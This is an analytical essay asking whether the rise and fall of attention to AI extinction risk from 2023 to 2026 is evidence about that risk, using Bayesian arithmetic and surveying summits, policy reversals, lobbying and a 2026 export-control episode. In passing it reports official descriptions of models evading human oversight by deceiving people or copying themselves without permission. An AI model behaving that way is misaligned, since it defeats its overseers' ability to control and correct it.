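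A cause unconnected with a belief's truth can't be enough to cast doubt on the belief, because nearly every belief has one. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) explains when such a cause should lower confidence. In one thought experiment, volunteers watch a video and then read data on pet therapy for elderly patients. One volunteer becomes convinced that the therapy works, and is later told that half the videos contained hidden cues that biased how viewers read the data. That volunteer now has a 50% chance of having been biased and should be less confident. The volunteer can't dismiss the worry by arguing that pet therapy does work, so they must have seen an unbiased video. Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken.

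People on both sides of the AI debate can give a version of the volunteer's bad reply, using the disputed belief to defend the process that produced it. Someone worried about AI may admit that the mood of 2023 drew them in, but call this fortunate because AI is dangerous. An accelerationist may say that an election finally made people see sense.

Vavova also discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford in the 1960s and accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language. Most of his contemporaries at Harvard heard the same arguments and rejected it. Cohen had no reason to think Oxford was the better guide, and Vavova concludes that he plausibly had reason to worry about his belief. Someone who suspects they would have found the arguments for AI risk convincing in June 2023 and silly in June 2025 is in much the same position.

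How far should such a person retreat? *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives a formula for the simplest case, an instrument that reads either "P" or "not P" and is right with probability r whichever is true. If p is one's credence in P beforehand, then after a reading of "P" it should be

p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)].

When r is 0.5, the instrument is no more reliable than a coin flip, and the formula reduces to p. Someone who was 0.8 confident that a wall is red, looked at it, and then learned that their colour vision is no better than chance should return to 0.8, or to 0.4 if they had started there.

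If public attention detects danger no better than chance, a person whose credence started at 0.20 returns to 0.20. Debunking the alarm of 2023 or the later calm therefore does not show whether AI is safe or dangerous. A debunked warning would count against the risk only if r were below 0.5, meaning that people were more likely to sound the alarm when the danger was slight. Few critics of the alarm make that strong a claim.

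Philosophers disagree about a harder case, in which the faulty instrument is one's own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces it with a pilot, Aisha, who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the sufferer noticing, and that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well she has reasoned. Many philosophers think she should become much less confident about the fuel. Others reply that her gauge readings haven't changed and that her altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. An awkward consequence of this reply is that if Aisha may trust her calculations each time, she can count them all as correct and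 conclude that altitude never affects her reasoning.

A person who worked through the arguments for AI risk during the excitement of 2023 has a problem somewhat like Aisha's, and may fairly ask whether the excitement affected their judgement. The respectability argument avoids this problem because it treats other people's acceptance as an instrument reading, like a thermometer's. Philosophers who reject the hypoxia verdict can still agree that one should ignore a broken thermometer. People who relied on the respectability argument can therefore give it less weight if political causes influenced that acceptance, as they would with any unreliable instrument.

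### Counting both shifts, or neither

The symmetry challenge has four main answers once political causes are considered: the rise and the fall both count as evidence, neither does, the rise counts for more than the fall, or only the weak version of the respectability argument holds.

Counting both shifts at full weight was reasonable for someone who knew that attention had risen and fallen but not why, but it is harder to defend now that the causes are partly known. It is better to count each shift only to the extent that evidence drove it. The reasons in *Vibe shifts* suggest that evidence drove some of the fall, because some people relaxed when the dangerous abilities they had read about failed to appear. For them, the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.95 favor the worried side too much. However, the same person often has both evidential and other reasons. A company head who was reassured by the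 research and also had funds to raise may not know which mattered more.

The view that neither shift counts fits the 0.21 in the table and follows naturally if attention works like the coin, but it is too strong as a claim about all attention. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger after decades of work on the technology, and it would be odd if the opinions of such people had no connection to the facts. People on both sides may also forget that anyone who holds this view can't cite the 2023 statement, the cooling of 2025 or the alarm of September 2026, and has to go back to the arguments about AI itself.

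### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A more promising defence of unequal treatment is that people have less reason to exaggerate when a warning goes against their interests. Alexander gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. The companies that went quiet about extinction, by contrast, had funds to raise and a new administration to please. It is not a double standard to take the rise more seriously if it included warnings that went against the speakers' interests, while the fall consisted of companies staying silent because it benefited them.

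Critics reply that talk of extinction is itself profitable. Ball argues that the AI industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that the danger is part of the myth. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and "demands unprecedented investment." O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, likewise thinks apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's need for capital. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilization can surely handle work emails, and connects the alarm of September 2026 to the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering.

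If this were the whole explanation, people with something to sell would warn more than people with nothing to sell. Alexander argues that they don't. Academics with no company ties are about as worried as company staff. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Some of the company heads also held their views long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and Amodei did not work in technology.

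A related charge is that companies want strict rules to shut out smaller competitors. *Vibe shifts* argues that if this were true, the large companies would have welcomed SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most powerful models. Instead, they either opposed it or lobbied to weaken it.

These replies work well against the claim that the warnings are a deliberate deception, which the more careful critics don't make. Serazio says that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not" and that the risks may also be real. Ball, in the article that describes the Hugging Face incident, accepts that Coxon and the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith, but still worries that such alarm can work as salesmanship. On this account, profit affects which sincere warnings an employer tolerates and an audience hears, so it can inflate attention even if nobody lies.

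The profit motive also doesn't easily explain the fall. Air Street Press notes that Amodei gave Congress a stark warning about biological weapons in 2023 and published a 15,000-word optimistic manifesto in 2024. Anthropic needed investors in both years. A critic who attributes both the warning and the optimism to the need for money has to say what changed between 2023 and 2024. Otherwise the explanation fits anything Amodei might have said, much as the witch-hunters' reasoning fitted every kind of behaviour.

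Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, makes what may be the best objection to relying on warnings that insiders make sacrifices to give. Karpf agrees that the insiders are sincere, but thinks they hold these beliefs because nearly all of them are Rationalists, members of an online community devoted to clear thinking who have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions. Karpf also doubts that the sacrifices are very large, predicting that Coxon would soon have another well-paid job in AI safety.

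This objection matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose employees of AI companies come to believe in the risk with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. Because warnings are good for business, believers issue them with probability 0.8 and unbelievers with probability 0.6. The probability of a warning is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72 if the risk is real and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.09, so a warning is almost useless as evidence of the risk.

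Suppose that only believers resign in protest, because resigning is a large sacrifice. A resignation then has a ratio of 0.6/0.3, or 2. The sacrifice makes the evidence much stronger, but no sacrifice can raise the ratio above 2, because it can prove only that the speaker believes. If Karpf is right, the employees would have come to believe in the risk almost regardless of the facts. With probabilities of belief of 0.6 and 0.55, even a sincere resignation has a ratio of only 1.09, the same as the advertisement.

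Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reaches a similar judgement about Coxon without the arithmetic. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years and could presumably testify to what people there were thinking, but some of Coxon's claims were speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. Karpf's explanation is less convincing for the academics in the survey, who would all have to have got the belief from one online community, but it may well explain some of the unanimity inside the companies.

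Warnings that involved personal sacrifice also coincide less closely with the rise in attention than the argument requires. Hinton left Google in 2023, but Kokotajlo resigned in 2024, when attention was already falling, and Coxon's resignation helped start the rebound of 2026. Most signatories of the 2023 statement gave up nothing by signing. Resignations are also a biased sample. The companies employ thousands of people, a few of whom might resign in alarm even if the danger were slight, and the many who looked at the same evidence and stayed don't make the news.

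The argument from interest therefore justifies giving extra weight to particular people, whatever year they spoke in, but not counting the whole rise at a ratio of 2 while ignoring the whole fall. It also applies to reassurance. Alexander mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried and runs a $3 billion AI company, so his lack of worry fits his interests. Reassurance would be most convincing from a safety researcher who gave up a career and a salary to say the danger was imaginary.

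### How weak the weak version can be

The remaining answer keeps only the weak version, which political causes hardly affect. If the objection was that no serious person believes in AI risk, Hinton's belief refutes it, whatever first drew his attention to the subject. The objection would hold again only if serious people stopped believing in AI risk.

The reader in the earlier example put the risk at 0.05 on the arguments alone and at 0.01 if no serious person accepted them. But by the rule of conservation, if learning that there were no serious believers would lower this reader's credence, learning that there were some must raise it above 0.05. Suppose the reader, before finding out, thought there was a 50% chance that serious believers existed. Then 0.05 = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × x, where x is the reader's credence after learning that they exist. So x is 0.09, and the weak version is fairly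 strong after all.

The reader can avoid this by having expected serious believers all along. If they were 95% sure that arguments this good would persuade some serious people, the same calculation puts their credence at 0.052 when they find such people and at 0.01 when they find none. That is as close to the weak version as probability theory allows. Finding serious believers barely raises the reader's credence, though it would fall sharply if those believers disappeared. This position suits a person who thinks the arguments are respectable on their own merits and was surprised, before 2023, by how few experts would defend them.

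A critic can still dispute the word "serious". If Karpf's description of the Rationalists applied to everyone who believes in the risk, the reader would be back at 0.01 even if nobody had changed their mind. But to show that it does, the critic would have to explain away Hinton, Bengio and a large share of the surveyed academics one by one, which is much harder than pointing to an election.

The weak version also limits what its holders can say when only some serious believers change their minds. Suppose half of the worried experts studied new evidence and announced that they had been wrong. Plenty of serious believers would remain, so the objection that there are none would still fail. But it would be unreasonable not to become less worried after so many informed changes of mind. Anyone who accepts this is treating expert opinion as evidence, and must also count the informed conversions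 to worry in earlier years as evidence of risk.

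## What governments did, and the reasons they gave

Political causes make the fall in official attention weak evidence about AI risk only if those causes influenced officials. The best record of what influenced them is what they signed and the reasons they published. If a government had decided by 2025 that AI was less dangerous than it had seemed in 2023, its officials would have had good reason to announce it, because that finding would have been one of the best arguments for lighter rules.

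### Four summits

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union took part in the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Their declaration, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), opens with AI's opportunities and turns to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, only in the fourth paragraph. There the governments warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from either deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

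The Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction or a permanent loss of control. An engineered pandemic that killed a million people but left humanity in charge of its future would count as a catastrophe in its sense. Even at the height of official concern, then, governments jointly endorsed something weaker than AI risk, so the declaration is not official confirmation of AI risk.

Six months later, in May 2024, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit dropped the word "catastrophic" but described the risks more specifically. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that "severe risks" could come from models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They recognised that such risks could also come from models with the ability or tendency to "evade human oversight", whether by deceiving people or by copying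 and adapting themselves without permission. This account of what losing control of a model might involve is closer to AI risk than anything in the Bletchley text, so the dropped word does not show that concern fell between the two summits.

The ministers in Seoul also agreed to try to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, aiming to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The British government, a co-host, put these thresholds first among the results in its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Twenty-seven countries and the EU joined the statement, but China did not.

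The statement issued at the Paris summit in February 2025 contains no thresholds (AI Action Summit, 2025). Its signatories set six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability. The word "safe" appears as one adjective in a list with others such as "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The signatories wrote nothing about catastrophic or severe harm, weapons, or systems that escape oversight, and the only thing they described as at risk from AI was "information integrity". Yet they also called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on AI safety, which they would probably not have done if they had decided the earlier warnings were mistaken.

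The declaration that governments adopted in New Delhi in February 2026 (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks". In a similarly worded sentence in the New Delhi declaration, they wrote only that it "remains important" to better understand "the potential security aspects". The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed this declaration, as did China and Russia.

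| Summit | Countries that signed | United States | Britain | China | The gravest danger in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Catastrophic" harm, deliberate or not |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | Weapons; models that evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes | Harm to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None; "security aspects" only |

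The summit declarations had less content as more governments signed them, partly because 87 governments can agree on less than 28 can. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a week that was "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and critics quoted in Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) found the text too generic to protect the public. The host also chooses the subject. Britain built its summit around safety, while France and India wanted to discuss investment and access. A delegation that signs the host's text has not necessarily changed its mind.

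If elections had caused the fall in warnings, governments that stayed in office should have kept warning. But of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 also signed the Paris text, which omitted the warning, and some of them, including France and China, had the same leader both times. So new governments in London and Washington can't fully explain the fall, though signing a text that someone else drafted is weak evidence of what a government believes.

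### Vance's speech and the two missing signatures

At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). He said it would be won by building, meaning power plants and chip factories.

Vance (2025), in *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, made four points: American AI should remain the world's standard, heavy regulation could kill a young industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. None of them concerns how likely a disaster is. Vance did say that AI would not replace human beings, but was talking about jobs. Towards the end, Vance compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones, and added that safety concerns should not all be dismissed. These remarks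 suggest that Vance did not believe the danger had turned out to be imaginary.

In one passage that bears indirectly on the evidence, Vance warned that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules serve the public or the company. This debunking argument gives some reason to discount what company heads said in 2023, but no reason to discount what academics said.

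The Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no reasons for refusing to sign, and thought the American and British refusals had opposite motives. A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), gave the House of Lords the same explanation almost word for word.

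If that was the real reason, Britain refused to sign because the statement was too weak on danger. Not everyone believed it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. Downing Street had mentioned "opportunity" as well as security, as LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports, and had to deny that it was following Washington. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might be mostly a signal to markets and trade partners. Under either explanation, Britain had not become less concerned about the danger.

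### Six reversals

Summit texts commit their signatories to little. Laws, orders and institutions are harder to change, but officials changed or abandoned several of them between September 2024 and the summer of 2026.

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and keep the means to shut a model down, and would have let them be sued over certain disasters. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Critics of the veto suspected that the technology industry's opposition had mattered more than his stated reasons, and they may have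 been right.

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. One provision of Biden's order, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. The revocation was a product of the change of government. Trump made it through an omnibus order that cancelled a long list of Biden's measures at once. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) opens by accusing the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and then turns to diversity programmes and the border.

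A second order, three days later, dealt only with AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) sets the goal of "global AI dominance" and calls for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also instructs officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. This review came after the revocation, and nobody had asked the officials whether the dangers that Biden's order addressed were real.

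Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", although its title, UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, could suggest another retreat. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that the institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to others and concentrate on the most serious risks. The letter is the only document behind these reversals in which an official makes a definite claim about whether the danger had grown or shrunk. Kyle said it had grown, citing "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the capabilities that matter most to national security. He also warned, referring to the International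 AI Safety Report, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

The U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This comes closer than most of the reasons governments gave to a claim about danger, since it implies that the old security arguments were a pretext. But Lutnick offered no evidence for that, and in the same statement he gave the renamed centre the job of testing models for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. His examples did not include a loss of human control over AI. The change gave AI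 risk in the strict sense a lower priority because nobody had yet demonstrated the danger. An undemonstrated danger may still be large, and a government that looks only for demonstrable risks will not learn whether it is.

The European Union's retreat had two parts. The first was the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, a September 2022 proposal to make it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue. The European Commission announced the planned withdrawal in February 2025. Its full explanation, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025), began "No foreseeable agreement". A committee of the European Parliament then called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*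 (2025), the formal notice followed on 6 October, and the Commission used the same words to withdraw an unrelated proposal on debt claims.

The Commission adopted its plan on the day Vance spoke, so some people connected the two, but the speech itself can hardly have changed a document adopted that same day. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have had some influence, but that the proposal's prospects were poor before the summit.

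The second part was a delay to the EU's AI Act. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or run inside medical devices, were due to apply from August 2026. They are now due to apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement gives competitiveness and simpler rules as the reasons. It traces the effort to two reports on Europe's economy and a call by EU leaders in November 2024 for a "simplification revolution". The same campaign has loosened rules on farming, chemicals and cars, so the delay is little evidence that AI has become less risky.

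| Date | Reversal | Reasons officials gave | Did they cite a finding of less danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | The bill targets models by size, not use | No |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Change of government; dominance; ideological bias | No |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its institute | National security; growth | No; Kyle cited rising capabilities |
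| June 2025 | The United States renames its institute | Innovation; opposition to regulation | No |
| February to October 2025 | The Commission drops the liability directive | No agreement in sight | No |
| June 2026 | The EU delays its high-risk rules | Competitiveness; simplification | No |

### What the missing finding is worth

None of the six was based on a finding that the danger was smaller. A critic could reply that published reasons are not always the real ones. Officials may have privately concluded that the warnings were overblown and seen no need to say so, because promises of growth are more popular than risk assessments.

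How much the silence proves depends on how likely officials would have been to speak. Suppose someone thinks there was a 30% chance that the officials behind these decisions had a real finding that the danger was smaller, and an 80% chance that officials with such a finding would have cited it. Officials without one would not have. After the silence, the chance that they had a finding is

0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.76 = 0.08.

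If politicians prefer cheerful messages so strongly that they would have cited the finding only 40% of the time, the chance falls much less, from 30% to 20%. The higher citation rate seems closer to the truth for Vance, who spent a whole speech arguing against caution to the people who most needed persuading, than for a Commission annex that drops a proposal in one sentence.

Some officials, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, said the warnings had been wrong, but the orders, letters and notices that carried out the reversals did not rely on that claim. Whether the claim is correct depends on the evidence about AI itself.

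When a government puts growth first, that is some evidence that it thinks the chance of extinction is tiny rather than, say, 10%, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. A state that fears a rival will build powerful AI anyway may hurry even if it thinks the technology is very dangerous, since holding back alone would leave it with the danger and without the power. This motive grows stronger as AI looks more capable, so Vance's comparison of AI with the steam engine is as consistent with believing AI is very dangerous as with believing it is safe. Ministers also neglect risks that they accept on paper, as they did with pandemics before 2020.

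The rise in government attention should also be judged by the reasons given for it. The governments at Bletchley said that the models' capabilities were changing fast and that nobody fully understood them. They cited no finding that the danger had grown. Such ignorance is a fair reason to investigate but a poor measure of danger, and a reader who thought the declaration rested on secret knowledge should have given it less weight even in 2023.

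However, the reasons governments gave in 2023 were somewhat more relevant to the danger than those they gave in 2025. Ignorance of what a model can do has some bearing on whether it is dangerous, while European competitiveness has almost none. For governments, then, the published record counts against premise 3 of the symmetry challenge, which requires that people's reasons for turning away from AI safety bore on the danger as much as their reasons for taking it up. Critics who want to keep the premise have to argue that the 2023 reasons were just as political, for instance that Britain held its summit to look important in a new industry. Many people did suspect that. But if they were right, the rise in government attention was weak evidence of danger to begin with, so its fall gives little reason to lower credence in AI risk.

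### What continued

Some of the work continued, and some of it grew. Britain's AI Security Institute still studies risks from advanced AI and now also develops and tests ways to reduce them, according to its page on the government's website, which lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The renamed American centre still tests commercial models through voluntary agreements with developers. Ministers stopped making speeches about safety while their staff kept looking for dangerous capabilities, which shows that public attention can fall while the work remains a priority.

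The EU's delay also left in place the part of the AI Act most relevant to AI risk. Duties on the makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and for the most powerful models they include assessing large-scale risks. According to the reference site Your AI Reference, the core duties did not change, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a bigger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office among the amendments. The postponed rules were mostly protections against unfair or faulty decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, so the delay is not evidence of what officials think about the risk of extinction.

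California provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same governor was in office throughout. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user and thereby contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A large state therefore wrote loss of control into law in September 2025, seven months after the Paris summit. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 and imposes far less liability. Its supporters conceded a lot to get it passed, but those concessions reduced the burdens on companies and left loss of control in the text.

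### Lobbyists and campaign money

Those burdens explain much of the pressure on officials, including the large AI companies' resistance to SB 1047. Business groups were delighted with Vance's speech in Paris. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's biggest business lobby, called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" and noted how well it matched the Chamber's own goals.

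In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of campaign committees that started with more than $100 million and opposed candidates who favoured strict AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. That side had much less money, but its existence makes it harder to argue that the whole industry wanted the same thing.

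This kind of lobbying makes the fall in attention weaker evidence against AI risk, because companies resist expensive rules whether or not their products are dangerous. Tobacco and oil companies resisted them, and a company with a perfectly safe model would also want to avoid being sued. The lobbying would strengthen the case for AI risk only if companies fought rules harder when they knew their products were more dangerous, and there is no good reason to think AI companies do.

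### The turn in 2026

Within 17 months of revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration brought back a version of the order's central idea, a safety review. It was responding to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose launch in April 2026 alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels because of its skill at cyberattacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

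Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks, who had by then left the White House, and from technology executives (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order Trump signed on 2 June was narrower, reflecting this lobbying. Under it, developers may let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier plan (Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*).

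The order also requires officials to devise a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. This revives an idea from Seoul, where ministers promised in May 2024 to work on thresholds for severe risk. They said nothing about thresholds in Paris. The order came two years after the Seoul promise, from the government most hostile to the safety agenda, and its threshold covers only cyber risk.

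The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order "a marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. But the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation (quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). The order expressly rules out compulsory licences.

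Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that night that the company had responded by shutting off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls at the end of June. DW also reports that officials had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

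Trump's officials had argued that restricting American AI helps China, but they then restricted it themselves, with no election in between. The episode is appealing as evidence of danger because a government's actions are stronger evidence when they go against its own programme.

But it is hard to judge what the order implies about AI risk. The government never published it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out, and Anthropic could say only that it cited national security. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear what had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions. A rule that keeps a model from foreigners while letting Americans use it is aimed at hostile people, and would do little to contain a model that was itself out of control. The action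 is decent evidence that officials thought the models were powerful, but only indirect evidence about AI risk, which also depends on whether people can keep control of such models.

The administration also didn't change its general opinion of regulation. Vice-President Vance dismissed it again in September 2026, the month Coxon's resignation set off the wider alarm. The government had blocked two models a few months earlier, but Vance evidently saw no contradiction, probably because the blocks concerned national security while regulation concerned the safety movement.

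### Correction, fashion or politics

People who welcomed the Paris turn regard it as a correction. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for rejecting "risk-averse" European regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new things without first proving them safe. In their view, governments overreacted in 2023 by letting speculation about the distant future crowd out the benefits of a useful technology, and they regained their sense of proportion in Paris.

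That may well be right about policy, but it concerns how governments should act when they don't know how large a danger is. A person can prefer permissionless innovation whether their credence in the danger is 0.05 or 0.001. The events of June 2026 count against this reading but do not refute it. Its supporters can reply that they never objected to acting on demonstrated risks, and that a model's ability to break into computers, unlike extinction, is a demonstrated risk.

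Whittlestone's explanation, that elections, other priorities and rivalry between states drew officials away from AI safety, fits the documents better, because nearly every reason in them falls under one of those three. It does less to explain June 2026, when officials restricted their own country's best models even though rivalry with China was as sharp as ever. Competition can also push a government towards control once it sees a model as a weapon that others might obtain.

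In February 2025, soon after the Paris turn, the forecaster Peter Wildeford predicted that the new consensus would not last. His prediction was fairly accurate for Washington, where pre-release testing returned in 16 months. It had not held for the summit texts a year later, since the New Delhi declaration had less substance than the Paris one. A new capability broke the consensus in the United States. If officials were calm only until a model did something alarming, their calm was a poor guide to what models would do.

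Writers at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October 2026 that the voluntary framework and export controls together amount to a licensing system in practice, despite the order's disclaimer. If so, governments' statements are an even worse measure of their concern than they were in 2025. The speeches and declarations of early 2026 barely mentioned safety, only a few months before the strictest action any American government had taken against an AI model.

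In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few races, but that the industry's campaign groups had done badly and that strong AI laws had become much more likely. If those laws pass, anyone who discounted the reversals of 2025 because a new president had taken office will also have to discount the laws as evidence of AI risk, since control of Congress will have changed too, unless the legislators can point to something they have learned about AI.

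## Whether events since 2023 refuted the warnings

Officials who turned away from AI safety cited no finding that the danger had shrunk, but others argued that events had shown the 2023 warnings were wrong. If they were right, the fall in attention was a sensible response to evidence, and anyone who had believed the warnings should have become less worried too.

### The case that the warnings failed

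*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the best-known accelerationist text, came too early to show that events had refuted the warnings. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm later backed Leading the Future, published it in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, when most of the warnings were only months old. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and listed "existential risk" among the names of a decades-long campaign against technology. A reader could agree with him about AI's potential benefits without becoming more confident that people can control it.

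Writers looking back from late 2024 and 2025 had more evidence to draw on. Air Street Press attributed part of the decline in attention to the fact that predicted dangerous abilities had not appeared, and it gave examples. Many of the eye-catching results in that year's safety research relied on "highly-convoluted attacks" that would be hard to repeat outside a laboratory. People had panicked about AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let a chatbot set itself tasks, but little came of it. Pundits had predicted before each major election that faked videos would wreck public debate, but this had not happened.

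Critics could also point to proposed limits that developers have passed without disaster. Several campaigners wanted to restrict AI models by the computation used to train them, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. According to Techdirt, the Center for AI Safety proposed banning freely downloadable models above 10²³ FLOPs, Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture suggested a cap of 10²⁴ on computing power, and the Future of Life Institute wanted strict rules above 10²⁵. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan notes that developers have since passed even 10²⁶ and that Chinese companies released powerful models with very little safety training, yet no catastrophic hack of the Pentagon followed.

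OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman had said that it felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject. The model set records on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), but Obsolete describes a string of bugs and a widespread feeling that it was a step backward in daily use. Amid this disappointment, David Sacks remarked that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI policy, added that the idea of imminent AGI, meaning AI that can do whatever people can, was "now effectively proven wrong".

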